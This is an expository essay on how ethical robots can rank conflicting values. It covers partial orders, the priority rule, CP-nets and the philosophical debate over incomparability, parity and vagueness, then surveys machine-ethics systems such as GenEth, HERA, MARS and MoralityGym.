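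Such conditions help explain why a designer might choose one rule over another. *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007), a working note by the logician Johan van Benthem, covers the simplest case, combining two orders. Among other conditions, the combined ranking of two options must depend only on how each order ranks those two, and if one order is indifferent between them, the combined ranking must follow the other. One set of conditions allows only two rules. Either one order takes priority, or both count equally and the options are incomparable when the orders conflict. These rules match the choices open to the care robot's designers, who can rank two values or leave them unranked.

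But the conditions include one called Overruling, which requires that if one order prevails over the other in a single clash, it prevails in every clash. Van Benthem concedes that the condition goes against the spirit of democracy. It also assumes much of what is in dispute, since a person who thinks privacy should sometimes win against safety and sometimes lose would reject it.

Van Benthem and Grossi state the general rule for yes-or-no properties, so it applies to bitstrings. Their version also ranks two options with the same string equally, whereas Gervois and colleagues define only when one action is strictly better. A later remark in van Benthem and Grossi's note restates the strict part of the order in the narrower form, which requires a single property to outrank all the opposing ones. The definition and the remark agree on the care robot's diamond, but only the definition ranks 1100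 above 0011 for the cleaning robot, so a programmer should use the definition.

Gervois and colleagues cite none of this work. They present their paper as, to their knowledge, a first attempt to connect the philosophical idea of superior values with rankings of this kind. Their contribution is best understood as an argument for using the rule in ethics, together with an account of what each step assumes. (Some self-driving cars' planning software uses the same rule with traffic rules in place of values.)

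### When one preference depends on another

The priority rule assumes that respecting a value is better than not respecting it, whatever else the option involves, but some preferences depend on the rest of the option. Suppose the resident would always rather have the door unlocked. When it is unlocked, she wants the tracker on in case she falls, but when it is locked, she wants nobody observing her.

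A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can record this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a CP-net as a diagram with a node for each feature of an outcome. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first, and each feature has a table that ranks its possible values in each case. The resident's network has an arrow from the door to observation. Each entry in a table compares two outcomes that differ in only one feature.

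Her preferences chain together as follows:

- With the door unlocked, she prefers being observed to being unobserved.
- If nobody is observing her, she prefers the door unlocked to locked.
- With the door locked, she prefers being unobserved to being observed.

The network therefore ranks all four combinations, from an unlocked door with the tracker on (best) to a locked door with the cameras on (worst). If the digits stood for "door unlocked" and "unobserved", the priority rule could not reproduce her reasons, because a 1 for "unobserved" would always have to count in an option's favour.

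Each table entry in a CP-net holds everything else equal, so it can't express that one feature matters more than another when the two conflict. If the care robot's four values were the features, with a 1 always preferred and no arrows between them, the network would give the componentwise order. An extension called TCP-nets adds statements about which of two features is more important. Gervois and colleagues plan to compare their own framework with both kinds of network.

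Designers may not need a network if the condition is a fact about the situation and not about the option. The robot chooses what to do with the door, so the preference about observation has to refer to another part of the same choice. But whether visitors are in the house is already settled when the robot decides, so designers can keep a separate partial order for each situation, as the ethical profiles for service robots do, and apply the priority rule to the order for the current situation.

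## What does it mean to say that two values cannot be ranked?

The care robot's diagram has no line between Autonomy and Privacy because its designers could not defend putting either above the other. Order theorists call such a pair incomparable, whatever the reason. Philosophers have argued about the reason for decades, and it matters to designers too because it affects whether they should look for a ranking, invent one or leave the values unranked.

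| Reading of the gap | What it claims about Autonomy and Privacy | What designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | They matter exactly as much as each other | Replace the gap with a tie |
| True incomparability | Neither outranks the other, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds | Leave the gap, since any line would be false |
| Parity | Neither outranks the other and they are not equal, but they are still comparable | Leave the gap and mark it as parity |
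| Ignorance | One outranks the other, or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Look for evidence |
| Vagueness | There is no definite fact about which ranks higher | Leave the gap, or choose a ranking by convention |

Sometimes two values seem impossible to rank only because the question doesn't say in what respect to compare them. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. Justice might rank above mercy as a basis for a secure state but below it as a way of being godly. Designers who ask whether Autonomy outranks Privacy should therefore say what the ranking is for, such as treating the resident well. Chang also distinguishes ranking from measuring. Designers can put Life first even though no unit measures both life and comfort.

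### The small-improvement argument

An argument about small improvements rules out equality for many pairs. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits it to Ronald de Sousa and names Joseph Raz among those who took it up. She imagines a choice between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy, where neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so they were not equally good.

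The care robot's strings have the same pattern. Take three options from the icy morning, all of which leave the resident's life unprotected:

- 0100: she walks to the shop with the tracker but without her warm coat.
- 0010: she stays in, unobserved, with the heating off.
- 0011: she stays in, unobserved, with the heating on.

The priority rule ranks 0011 above 0010 because the heating adds comfort and changes nothing else. It does not rank 0100 against either of them, because the walk is better for Autonomy, staying in is better for Privacy, and neither value outranks the other. If 0100 and 0010 were tied, any outcome ranked above one would also rank above the other, so 0011 would rank above 0100. Since the rule does not rank 0011 above 0100, 0100 and 0010 are not tied.

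This result follows from the rule, so it can't show that the designers were right to leave the gap, but it can help them find out what they meant by the gap. They can ask themselves whether turning on the heating would settle the choice between the walk and the morning indoors. If it would, they think Autonomy and Privacy are equally important and should record a tie. If they would still be just as stuck, they don't think the two values are equally important.

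### Why items on the same row need not be equal

In *Writing a Moral Code*, McGrath and Gupta treat a missing ranking as equality. Besides the example of the parent's twins, they put Socrates and Confucius on the same row because we may be unable to choose which of them a car should run over, and they then call such alternatives equal. But we could lack a basis for ranking them under any of the readings in the table.

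A shared row also cannot indicate equality, because the walk, 0100, could be drawn beside either 0010 or 0011, which are not equal to each other.

One of McGrath and Gupta's own examples fails the heating test. They write that most universities would like to value free expression and the protection of vulnerable groups equally. Suppose that cancelling a hostile speaker's talk would also save a security guard's wages for the evening. If the reasons for and against cancelling were exactly equal, those wages would settle the matter. Few people on either side would accept that, which suggests that they regard the two commitments as unranked and not as equal. Equality is more plausible for the twins. Even so, a parent who could save one child together with a favourite toy might deny that the toy should decide. (That could be because the lives are not exactly equal in the relevant sense, or because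 a toy has no business counting in such a choice.)

The mistake affects what McGrath and Gupta conclude. They ask whether a choice between equal alternatives might not be a moral matter at all, since there is nothing to measure. Even if that is true of alternatives that really are equal, it doesn't apply to Autonomy and Privacy, because people who can't rank those two have plenty of moral reasons on each side.

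### Is there a ranking that nobody knows?

Perhaps one career is better than the other and we just can't tell which. Chang attributes this view to Donald Regan, among others. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails at its first step. The philosophical career might have been so much better that $1,000 a year would not make up the difference.

Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Nobody is better placed than you to judge what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing.

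A sceptic can accept this about drinks and still doubt it about careers or values, where nobody has that kind of authority. Chang adds the case of a committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, for a post. Its members read everything both have written, take advice from around the world and conclude that neither is more talented. According to Chang, they have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Anyone who thinks such committees are always mistaken has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often.

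She also has a version that doesn't depend on judging particular cases. The legal career would be better than the philosophical one if the lawyer's salary were high enough, and worse if it were low enough. Suppose that adding a single dollar can never change the legal career from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, neither career is better. The two can't be equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would change it from worse to better, contrary to the assumption.

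This argument is valid, but people who believe in a hidden ranking can reject the assumption about the dollar. They think there is an exact salary at which the legal career becomes better than the other, though nobody knows what it is. Chang's argument makes their view seem less natural but does not refute it.

When a care robot's designers can't rank two values, the first explanation to check is still that a ranking exists but they don't know it, because they can look for the missing information. They might be unsure whether to favour the walk or the unobserved afternoon only because they don't know how much this resident minds wearing a tracker, and they can ask her. If they know her wishes, have tried both arrangements and still can't rank the two values, that explanation becomes less convincing.

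### True incomparability or parity?

If neither option is better and they are not equal, the traditional conclusion is that they can't be compared. Raz holds this view. According to Chang's *Introduction* (1997), he thinks that reasons narrow a person's options to a set of eligible ones. The person then simply chooses among these, and any choice is rational. Chang's later article *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* presents Raz's work as the best philosophical defence of the idea that hard choices involve incomparable options. But she objects that he treats practical reasoning in general as if it worked like narrower systems such as the law.

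In *Incomparable Values*, Nolt (2022) argues for incomparability from a small set of axioms. He holds that values are often partially ordered and that people have little reason to expect them to form a single line from good to bad. He criticises the practice of summarising partially ordered data with a linear index. A care robot does this when it gives each option a points total, which hides any cases where two options cannot be ranked against each other. Nolt also thinks that philosophers obscure incomparability when they rely on parity, which he considers inadequately defined.

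Parity is Chang's own proposal. She thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" may not be the only ways two things can compare. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would say that two identical bowls of ice cream can't be compared, since neither is tastier. This person would be overlooking a third relation, "equally good". Chang suggests that people who call two things incomparable because neither is better and they aren't equally good overlook a fourth, parity.

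Chang's main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Talentlessi could improve in many small steps, each in a single respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that such a small change could make two comparable artists incomparable. If no step does, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. None of the three familiar relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between them, so she concludes that a fourth one does.

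Chang makes an exception that matters for robots. Her argument assumes that we compare things by balancing one respect against another, but some rules compare things without balancing. Suppose we can't weigh your well-being against mine, so we use the componentwise order, with an amount of well-being for each of us in place of a digit. If you have 10 and I have 9 in one situation, and you have 9 and I have 10 in another, the rule can't rank them. If your 9 rises to 10, the second situation ranks higher. Here a small change in one respect makes an incomparable pair comparable, so the step-by-step argument fails.

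The priority rule doesn't balance values either. It leaves 0100 and 0010 unranked, but if the robot unlocks the door for the resident who was staying in, without observing her, 0010 becomes 0110, which ranks above 0100. Chang's argument therefore gives designers no reason to treat their robot's unranked strings as being on a par. It might still apply to the underlying options, if the designers think that enough privacy could make up for a small loss of autonomy. In that case, the digits omit the amounts of privacy and autonomy that the designers would need to balance.

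Parity and true incomparability both appear as a missing line in a Hasse diagram, so a reader can't tell them apart. Chang makes a similar complaint about decision theory, saying that partial orderings don't capture all the attitudes a rational person can have towards two options. Designers who believe in parity would need a separate mark for pairs that are on a par.

### Is the comparison vague?

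Another explanation is that words like "better" are vague. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), Broome asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and thinks there is no determinate answer. Impressiveness depends on several factors, and nothing determines exactly how much weight each has relative to the others.

To study such cases, Broome lines up a series of churches from less to more impressive and compares each with Stonehenge. As Piggins and Salles (2007) explain, the churches at one end are less impressive than Stonehenge and those at the other end are more impressive. The churches in between fall in what Broome calls a zone of indeterminacy. This zone accounts for the small-improvement argument without incomparability or a fourth relation, because a slightly more impressive church can still be in the zone, just as a man on the border of baldness can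 gain a hair and still be on the border. In a later reply to critics, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument on its own is compatible with vagueness.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. Suppose a band of churches were truly incomparable with Stonehenge, and the band's upper edge were vague. For a church on that edge, it would be false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but not false that the church is more impressive. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make the church more impressive, just as one object is heavier if the scales tip even slightly toward it. But then the edge wouldn't be vague. So if the band's edges are vague, the whole band must be vague.

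The comparison with scales is the weak point. Chang replies that a slight asymmetry decides the matter only for things that, like weight, come in measurable units. Nobody has a unit that measures both autonomy and privacy. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), also doubts Broome's argument and builds a formal model in which vagueness and incomparability can exist together. But the vagueness view doesn't depend on Broome's argument. Elson, in *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017), claims that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these cases, and he doesn't use Broome's principle.

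Chang's case against vagueness turns on how people may settle the question. Jack must sort things into two piles, with nothing depending on the result. Herbert is on the border of baldness, so Jack can flip a coin to decide whether he goes in the "bald" pile. If Jill puts him in the other pile, she and Jack have nothing to argue about. Now Jack must decide whether keeping a certain promise would be morally better than bringing about great happiness. Chang says that a coin can't settle this one. If Jill disagrees with him, the two of them have a real dispute, and each can give reasons. (She is discussing which option is better, and she allows that someone who must act at once may have to choose arbitrarily.)

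Chang's contrast fits the care robot. If designers flipped a coin to decide that autonomy outranks privacy, the resident's family could fairly say that the designers had not answered the question. But the contrast doesn't rule out vagueness. People argue about moral words in clear cases as well as borderline ones, so "better" could be vague and still be worth arguing about. Chang replies that existing theories of vagueness all let people settle borderline cases by stipulation, so her opponents would need a new theory.

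Vagueness may also undermine Chang's argument about Talentlessi. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which a single grain of sand must be a heap, because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chang doubts that "comparable" is vague in this way, since things don't seem to be more or less comparable. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that this defence fails and that her argument depends on exactly this vagueness. Making "comparable" precise would not obviously help Chang. Either some small step in the series would then cross a sharp boundary, which she denies is possible, or every sculptor in the series would be comparable with Mozart, which is what she set out to prove. The dispute was still going in 2022, when Andersson and Herlitz published chapters by both Broome and Chang in *Value Incommensurability*.

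Designers can use the priority rule without settling whether two values are truly incomparable or "more important" is vague. On one standard treatment of vagueness, a vague statement is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. If the acceptable ways of making "more important" precise are the diamond's two linear extensions, the definite verdicts are those on which both extensions agree, and these are the priority rule's 112 verdicts. A designer who believes in true incomparability and one who believes in vagueness could therefore build the same robot and disagree only about how to describe the eight open pairs.

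### Unrankable values, rankable options

Even if nobody can rank two values in the abstract, many options that involve them are easy to rank. Chang shows this by comparing a trivial instance of one value with an outstanding instance of another. For example, Mozart easily ranks above Talentlessi, a bad sculptor, although music and sculpture are very different. Another of her examples compares happiness with the pleasure of eating. The happiness of a good romantic relationship would add more to a woman's life than her favourite dessert, but the best meal she ever has would add more than the happiness of birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance.

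A choice between Autonomy and Privacy can also be easy when much more of one is at stake than of the other. Suppose the resident can choose her radio station by voice only if the robot streams video from every room, including the bathroom. Otherwise the robot chooses the station and keeps the cameras off. Almost everyone would turn the cameras off, because the gain in autonomy is small and the loss of privacy is huge. But if the designers give Autonomy a 1 whenever she gets to choose, the options are 1101 and 1011. The tracked walk and the unobserved afternoon have the same strings, so the robot treats this choice as equally hard.

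A threshold for the Autonomy digit would remove the most trivial instances, such as picking a radio station, but those above it would still vary widely.

Chang's cases also raise a question about the rankings the designers do accept. In her account, facts about abstract values depend on facts about their instances. To compare happiness with the pleasure of eating, an all-knowing judge would compare every instance of one with every instance of the other, in all possible circumstances, before reaching a general verdict. The care robot's designers instead rank the values first and use that ranking to rank the options.

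If Chang is right, "Autonomy outranks Comfort" can't mean that every instance of autonomy matters more than every instance of comfort. Choosing a radio station, for example, does not matter more than spending the night in a warm room. The ranking could be a rule of thumb with exceptions, or a judgment about how most instances compare. But the priority rule puts Autonomy first every time the two conflict. Designers who use that rule are also claiming that no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of autonomy, and they need to defend that claim separately.

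### What this means for robots

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), apply this debate to machines and defend four claims. They begin by agreeing with Chang that comparing very different things is difficult but rarely impossible. Two delivery routes or two job applicants can nearly always be compared in some respect, so they see no reason to expect a sophisticated robot to freeze when a comparison is hard.

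Laitinen and Sahlgren also claim that judging value would be hard for robots even if every pair could be ranked. Robots detect descriptive facts, such as how many minutes a camera has been on, and value doesn't change in proportion to those facts. For example, a person's tenth car adds much less value than the first. A machine with one part missing may be worthless as a machine, though each remaining part keeps its value. Lying is usually bad but can be good in a bluffing game. They add that some properties come in degrees only up to a threshold. Once people are capable enough to run their own lives, they have the full right to do so, and becoming more capable doesn't increase that right. A single digit can represent such a right better than it can represent how much privacy someone has lost.

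Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that parity, if it exists, would make matters considerably worse because it is not transitive. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly improved Michelangelo, but the improved Michelangelo is better than the original, so those two are not on a par. A system that learned from human judgements would therefore need a new kind of training data, with labels for pairs of items as well as scores for single ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare this to recording who loves whom, which nobody can work out from facts about each person separately.

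This is a problem for a system that scores each item, but less of one for a robot that uses a partial order. If A and B are unranked, and so are B and C, A and C may still be ranked, whatever the reason the other pairs are unranked. The strings 0010, 0100 and 0011 follow this pattern, as do the three artists. The care robot doesn't need labels for pairs, because it computes which strings are unranked from their digits and the rankings of values. This method can't distinguish parity from other reasons for being unranked, but the robot can compare strings without that distinction.

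Laitinen and Sahlgren mention partial orders but worry that equal items and items on a par might end up in the same rank, which would hide small differences between them. That would happen in a list divided into tiers, but not in a Hasse diagram, where a line runs from Michelangelo up to his improved version and Mozart is connected to neither.

Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can create a new reason to choose one by committing themselves to it, much as a promise creates a duty. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that robots can't do this. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will or personal authority that others ought to respect, so its choice gives nobody a new reason.

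They don't think designers can make the commitment for the robot either. A robot built always to prefer one option to another would not recognise the choice as hard, and it might face a new hard choice if someone slightly improved the option it had been told to reject. Designers may also lack the right kind of authority, just as someone who rigs a voting machine controls the result but has not cast the citizens' votes for them.

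The point about new hard choices applies to a commitment between two particular options, not to one between values. If the care robot's designers put Autonomy above Privacy, every pair of strings has a ranking, and turning on the heating does not undo any of those rankings. The objection about authority is stronger, because the designers would be committing someone else to give up her privacy.

The resident does have that authority. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that users can exercise such powers through technology, but they argue that settings chosen in advance will run into hard cases of their own. They say the robot would have to stop and phone the user for her to make a particular hard choice. That seems too strict. People leave written instructions about future medical treatment, and doctors who follow them are carrying out the patient's decision. A resident who says she would always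 rather wear the tracker than stay in has likewise made a commitment that covers future mornings, and a robot that unlocks the door is acting on her commitment without needing to make its own. Her instructions won't cover everything. For the cases they miss, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest looking more closely at a simpler approach, in which both options are treated as good enough and the robot flips a coin.

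## Who sets the order, and how have ethical robots been given one?

The care robot's designers ranked its four values themselves and left one pair unranked. Other systems take their priorities from ethicists, from the people who must approve a robot before use, or from the people it serves. Of seven systems published between 2013 and 2026, only two deliberately leave some options unranked. In the other five, every pair of options is either ranked or tied.

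### An order learned from ethicists

Ethicists who disagree about general theories often agree about particular cases. *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) presents GenEth, a program that learns an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree. An ethicist describes a case, says which of two actions is right, and names the features that matter, such as harm. The program turns each feature into a duty, scores how far each action satisfies or violates it, and searches for a rule that fits every case so far. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist to say what distinguishes them.

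Their example is a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. When the reminder fails, the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer. An ethicist gave the program these cases:

- The patient refuses and will come to harm without the medicine. The robot should notify.
- The patient refuses, and the medicine would only make her a little more comfortable. The robot should not notify.
- The patient refuses, and the medicine would clear up debilitating symptoms. The robot should notify.
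- The medicine would bring a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond at all. The robot should notify.

Under the rule the program learned, notifying is right if it scores higher on preventing harm or on maintaining interaction with the patient, or at least 3 points higher on benefit. Otherwise, it is right only if it scores no more than 1 point lower on preventing harm, interaction and autonomy, and no more than 3 points lower on benefit. Autonomy therefore outweighs a small benefit but not a large one, which would be impossible under a fixed ranking of the two values.

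Anderson and Anderson describe such a principle as transitive, with tied actions grouped together, so that a robot could use it to sort any list of actions. The rule for reminders doesn't quite work that way. Suppose the robot has three actions that are level on harm and interaction, with these scores:

| Action | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the reminders off, as the patient asks | −2 | +1 |
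| Leave a note by the bed | 0 | 0 |
| Call a nurse | +2 | −1 |

The note ties with each of the other two actions, because a difference of 2 on benefit and 1 on autonomy is too small to decide between them. But calling the nurse scores 4 points higher on benefit than switching the reminders off, so it wins. If the note's ties were real, those two actions would also tie. They don't, so the note's ties behave like gaps in the order. This problem wouldn't arise for a robot with only two actions, as in the original example.

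In 2014 Anderson and Anderson reported that they had checked principles from several domains with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the program captures what ethicists think, but weaker evidence of what patients, who are the ones who refuse the medicine, think.

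### Permission without a ranking

A robot can also do without any ranking of values. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, a software library that lets a robot judge an action by several ethical principles. One principle applies the componentwise order to good and bad consequences and permits any option that no other option beats. Programmers give each consequence a positive or negative number, but this principle uses only the sign.

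Lindner and colleagues tried the principle on three dilemmas:

- A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The principle permits both options, because each saves somebody whom the other doesn't.
- An elderly man won't exercise unless his robot tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The principle permits both lying and not lying, because the lie gives him a false belief but improves his health.
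- An overloaded boat will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest one into the sea. The principle permits only throwing him overboard, because he dies either way and the other three survive.

In all three cases, a utilitarian principle, which adds up the numbers, permits only the intervention. The principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good, permits the intervention on the track and in the boat but forbids the lie. Lindner and colleagues see an advantage in having several principles, because more people are likely to accept an action that all the principles permit, and the robot can hesitate and ask when the principles conflict.

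Another of their examples shows the drawback of having no ranking. A robot must either bake a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know which of these humans value. It starts by giving equal probability to four possibilities: only cakes are good, only deaths are good, both are, or neither is. Then it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing. After updating, it gives a 20% chance that the utilitarian principle permits the killing, but a 36% chance that the componentwise principle does. The extra 16 points come from the possibility that cakes and deaths are both bad. In that case, the utilitarian principle forbids the killing because three deaths count as worse than a cake, but the componentwise principle permits it because it doesn't rank one bad thing against another.

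### Values in layers

MARS, the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System, puts values in layers, and any value in a higher layer outranks any value in a lower one. Badea first circulated the system in 2021 and illustrates it in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (2022) with a well-known case. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to survive. Carla, also a diabetic, has some at home that he could take without her knowledge. Taking it promotes Hal's life and demotes Carla's life and her property rights.

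The person who builds the model supplies the layers, and the layers determine the outcome. A selfish Hal puts his own life first, Carla's second and property third, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer. If MARS adds up the effects within each layer, the two lives cancel out, so the effect on property determines his choice and he leaves the insulin alone.

Badea presents layers as a way to avoid a total order, and the care robot's diamond fits into three layers: Life, then Autonomy and Privacy, then Comfort. But layers can't represent every partial order. Thrift is unranked against both Autonomy and Comfort, so it would have to share a layer with both, and Autonomy then couldn't outrank Comfort.

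A layer also needs a rule for conflicts within it. Badea's simplest rule, meant for total orders, prefers one action to another if it does better on some value and the two are equal on every value ranked higher. If the care robot used this rule on the diamond, the tracked walk and the unobserved afternoon would each be preferred to the other. MARS recommends actions to which no other is preferred, so if only those two were available, it would recommend neither.

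Badea tested MARS on the inputs of earlier systems and reproduced their results by picking a suitable rule for each. This shows that MARS is flexible, but not that any of its verdicts are right, because a different rule could have produced different ones.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) also uses layers, but compares whole plans. Its values are statements about what happens over time, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous". To compare two plans, the robot finds the highest layer in which they satisfy different values. One plan is better if it satisfies every value in that layer that the other does, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value in that layer that the other doesn't, neither ranks above the other.

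This is the priority rule restricted to layered orders, because the top differences between two plans always lie in the highest layer where they differ. For the care robot, it would give the same 112 verdicts and leave the same eight pairs open. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts the satisfied values in each layer. Counting would make the robot treat Autonomy and Privacy as equal, so four of the eight open pairs would become ties and Comfort would settle the other four. The robot would then choose between the icy walk and the morning indoors based on the heating, and designers who regard Autonomy and Privacy as unranked should not accept that.

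In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The robot's top value is never to be dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. A setting called the degree of morality determines where its two goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay, rank among these values.

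| Situation | Order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, away from the theatre | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask |
| Urgent delivery, away from the theatre | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn |
| Urgent delivery, near the theatre | Danger, goals, annoyance | Ask |

Grandi and colleagues advise against ranking the goals above danger. But treating urgency as a lower degree of morality is odd. The robot hurries because a patient in surgery may need the blood, but the patient's life isn't on its list of values. If designers added it, the robot could choose the horn for a moral reason, and they would also have to decide whether a patient's life outranks the danger near the theatre.

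The example is worked out on paper, not run on a robot. Comparing two given plans takes little computing, but checking that no possible plan beats a given one is as hard as classical planning. A robot may therefore have to use a plan that it can't prove is maximal.

### Ranking whole moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) also uses the Hal and Carla example, but it ranks moral theories. One theory considers only Hal's welfare, another only Carla's, and a third forbids stealing. The stakeholders who must approve a system, such as owners, regulators or affected people, give each theory a rank, and several theories may share one. A shared rank can mean either that the stakeholders have no preference or that they are uncertain, so the format does not distinguish a tie from a gap in the order.

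When equally ranked theories conflict, the robot judges each plan in hindsight from every possible outcome. It records an objection if, by a theory's standard, another plan turned out better and could have been expected to. It drops the objection if the criticised plan is better by the standard of a higher-ranked theory. The robot then weights the remaining objections by the probability of each outcome and picks the plan with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call the plan's non-acceptability.

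In the simulation, Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away. Without insulin, he has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step, while Carla has a 10% chance without hers.

| Ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Takes the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Takes the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Stays at home | 0 |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing at the same rank | Takes the insulin | 0.237 |

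Hal takes the insulin whether his welfare ties with Carla's or outranks it, but the objections to doing so disappear once his comes first. The ranking stops Carla's complaint from counting without answering it, so stakeholders who want to know how contested a decision is should hesitate to break a tie. The method also takes much more computation for larger problems, because the number of outcomes to look back from can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

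### Can agents learn to follow a ranking?

A robot that is given an order may not follow it. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, February 2026) provides 98 small simulated worlds, most of them variations on the trolley problem, for testing agents that learn by trial and error. Designers give each norm a different strength, so the norms form a total order, called a morality chain.

In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Flipping a switch reduces the deaths to three, and pushing a bystander onto the track reduces them to one. The agent should flip the switch if the norm against personally causing harm outranks the norm of minimising deaths, and push the bystander if the ranking is reversed.

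Rosen and colleagues score an agent with a weighted sum that approximates the dictionary order. With two norms and their example settings, the weights are 200 and 1. The higher-ranked norm determines which of two agents scores better unless they differ on it by less than half a percentage point, in which case the lower-ranked norm can outweigh it.

They compared five kinds of agent under four chains and report scores from 0 to 1 for 14 combinations of chain and scenario:

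| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on task reward minus a penalty for breaking norms | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Trained to keep the penalty below a limit (constrained policy optimisation) | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Trained to keep the penalty below a limit (Lagrangian method) | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Trained on task reward alone | 0.019 | 0.520 |
| Acting at random | 0.051 | 0.955 |

The agent that subtracted a penalty did best in all 14. The one trained on task reward alone did worse than random behaviour in 12, so learning to do the job well made it worse at respecting the norms. The high scores should be read with caution, because the penalty comes from the same chain as the score and the top norm accounts for most of both. The two most successful kinds of agent often neglected lower norms, including the one against damaging themselves.

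The benchmark tests whether an agent can follow a chain, but not whether following it is desirable. Rosen and colleagues also concede that a strict chain can't represent dilemmas in which conflicting norms have equal force. It can't represent an unranked pair such as Autonomy and Privacy either.

### Orders supplied by users

The service robots in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, published in June 2026, take their priorities from the people they serve. Each user rates claims such as being elderly or having a small child from 1 to 5. The framework's definition allows pairs of claims to have no order between them, but because the ratings are numbers, every pair is either tied or ranked. One user, Alice, gives elderly and disabled people a 2 each, so the two tie.

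The robot then adds up the numbers. It is urgently guiding Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Under Alice's numbers, her own claims total 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's total 2. Under Bob's numbers, Alice's claims total 5 + 3 = 8 and his own total 4. Alice's total is higher in both profiles, so the robot stays with her.

Adding the numbers means a user's top priority can lose to several lower ones. Alice gives people with health conditions a 5, her highest number. But someone who is elderly, disabled and in a hurry would score 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and go ahead of someone who has only a health condition.

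To protect privacy, the robot reveals claims one at a time inside its own software. It starts with the person interrupting and checks whether the other person's profile would give way. This can go wrong when each person thinks the other should go first, because the robot then serves whoever interrupts. Suppose a parent thinks elderly people should go first, and an elderly man thinks parents of small children should. If the man interrupts, the parent's profile gives way and the robot serves him. The reverse happens if the parent interrupts.

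The simulated test didn't reveal this. It used all 45 pairs of ten fictional users and ran each pair twice, so that each person was the interrupter once. All 90 results matched outcomes the researchers had worked out by hand, and none depended on who interrupted, so the users evidently included no such polite pair. The test confirms that the software follows the method, but real users haven't yet said whether they accept its decisions.

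| System | What is ranked | Kind of order | Who supplies it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth, 2013 | Actions, by scores on duties | Ties intended, no gaps | Ethicists | Comparison with ethicists' answers |
| HERA's componentwise principle, 2017 | Options, by their consequences | Partial, with gaps | Programmers | Worked dilemmas |
| MARS, 2021 | Values | Layers | The person building the model | Reproducing earlier systems' results |
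| Logic-based planning, 2022 | Values and goals | Layers, with gaps between plans | Designers | Worked example |
| Planning across theories, 2025 | Moral theories | Ranks, with ties | Stakeholders | Simulated insulin case |
| MoralityGym, 2026 | Norms | Total | Designers | Simulated agents |
| Self-negotiation, 2026 | Claims to be served first | Numbers, with ties | Users | 90 simulated conflicts |

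### Do people have a fixed order to give?

All these methods assume that somebody has priorities stable enough to write down. The medicine cases suggest that people's priorities often depend on how much is at stake. The ethicist put autonomy ahead of a little comfort but behind relief from debilitating symptoms, which is a trade-off rather than a ranking. These are only a few cases, though, chosen to teach a program.

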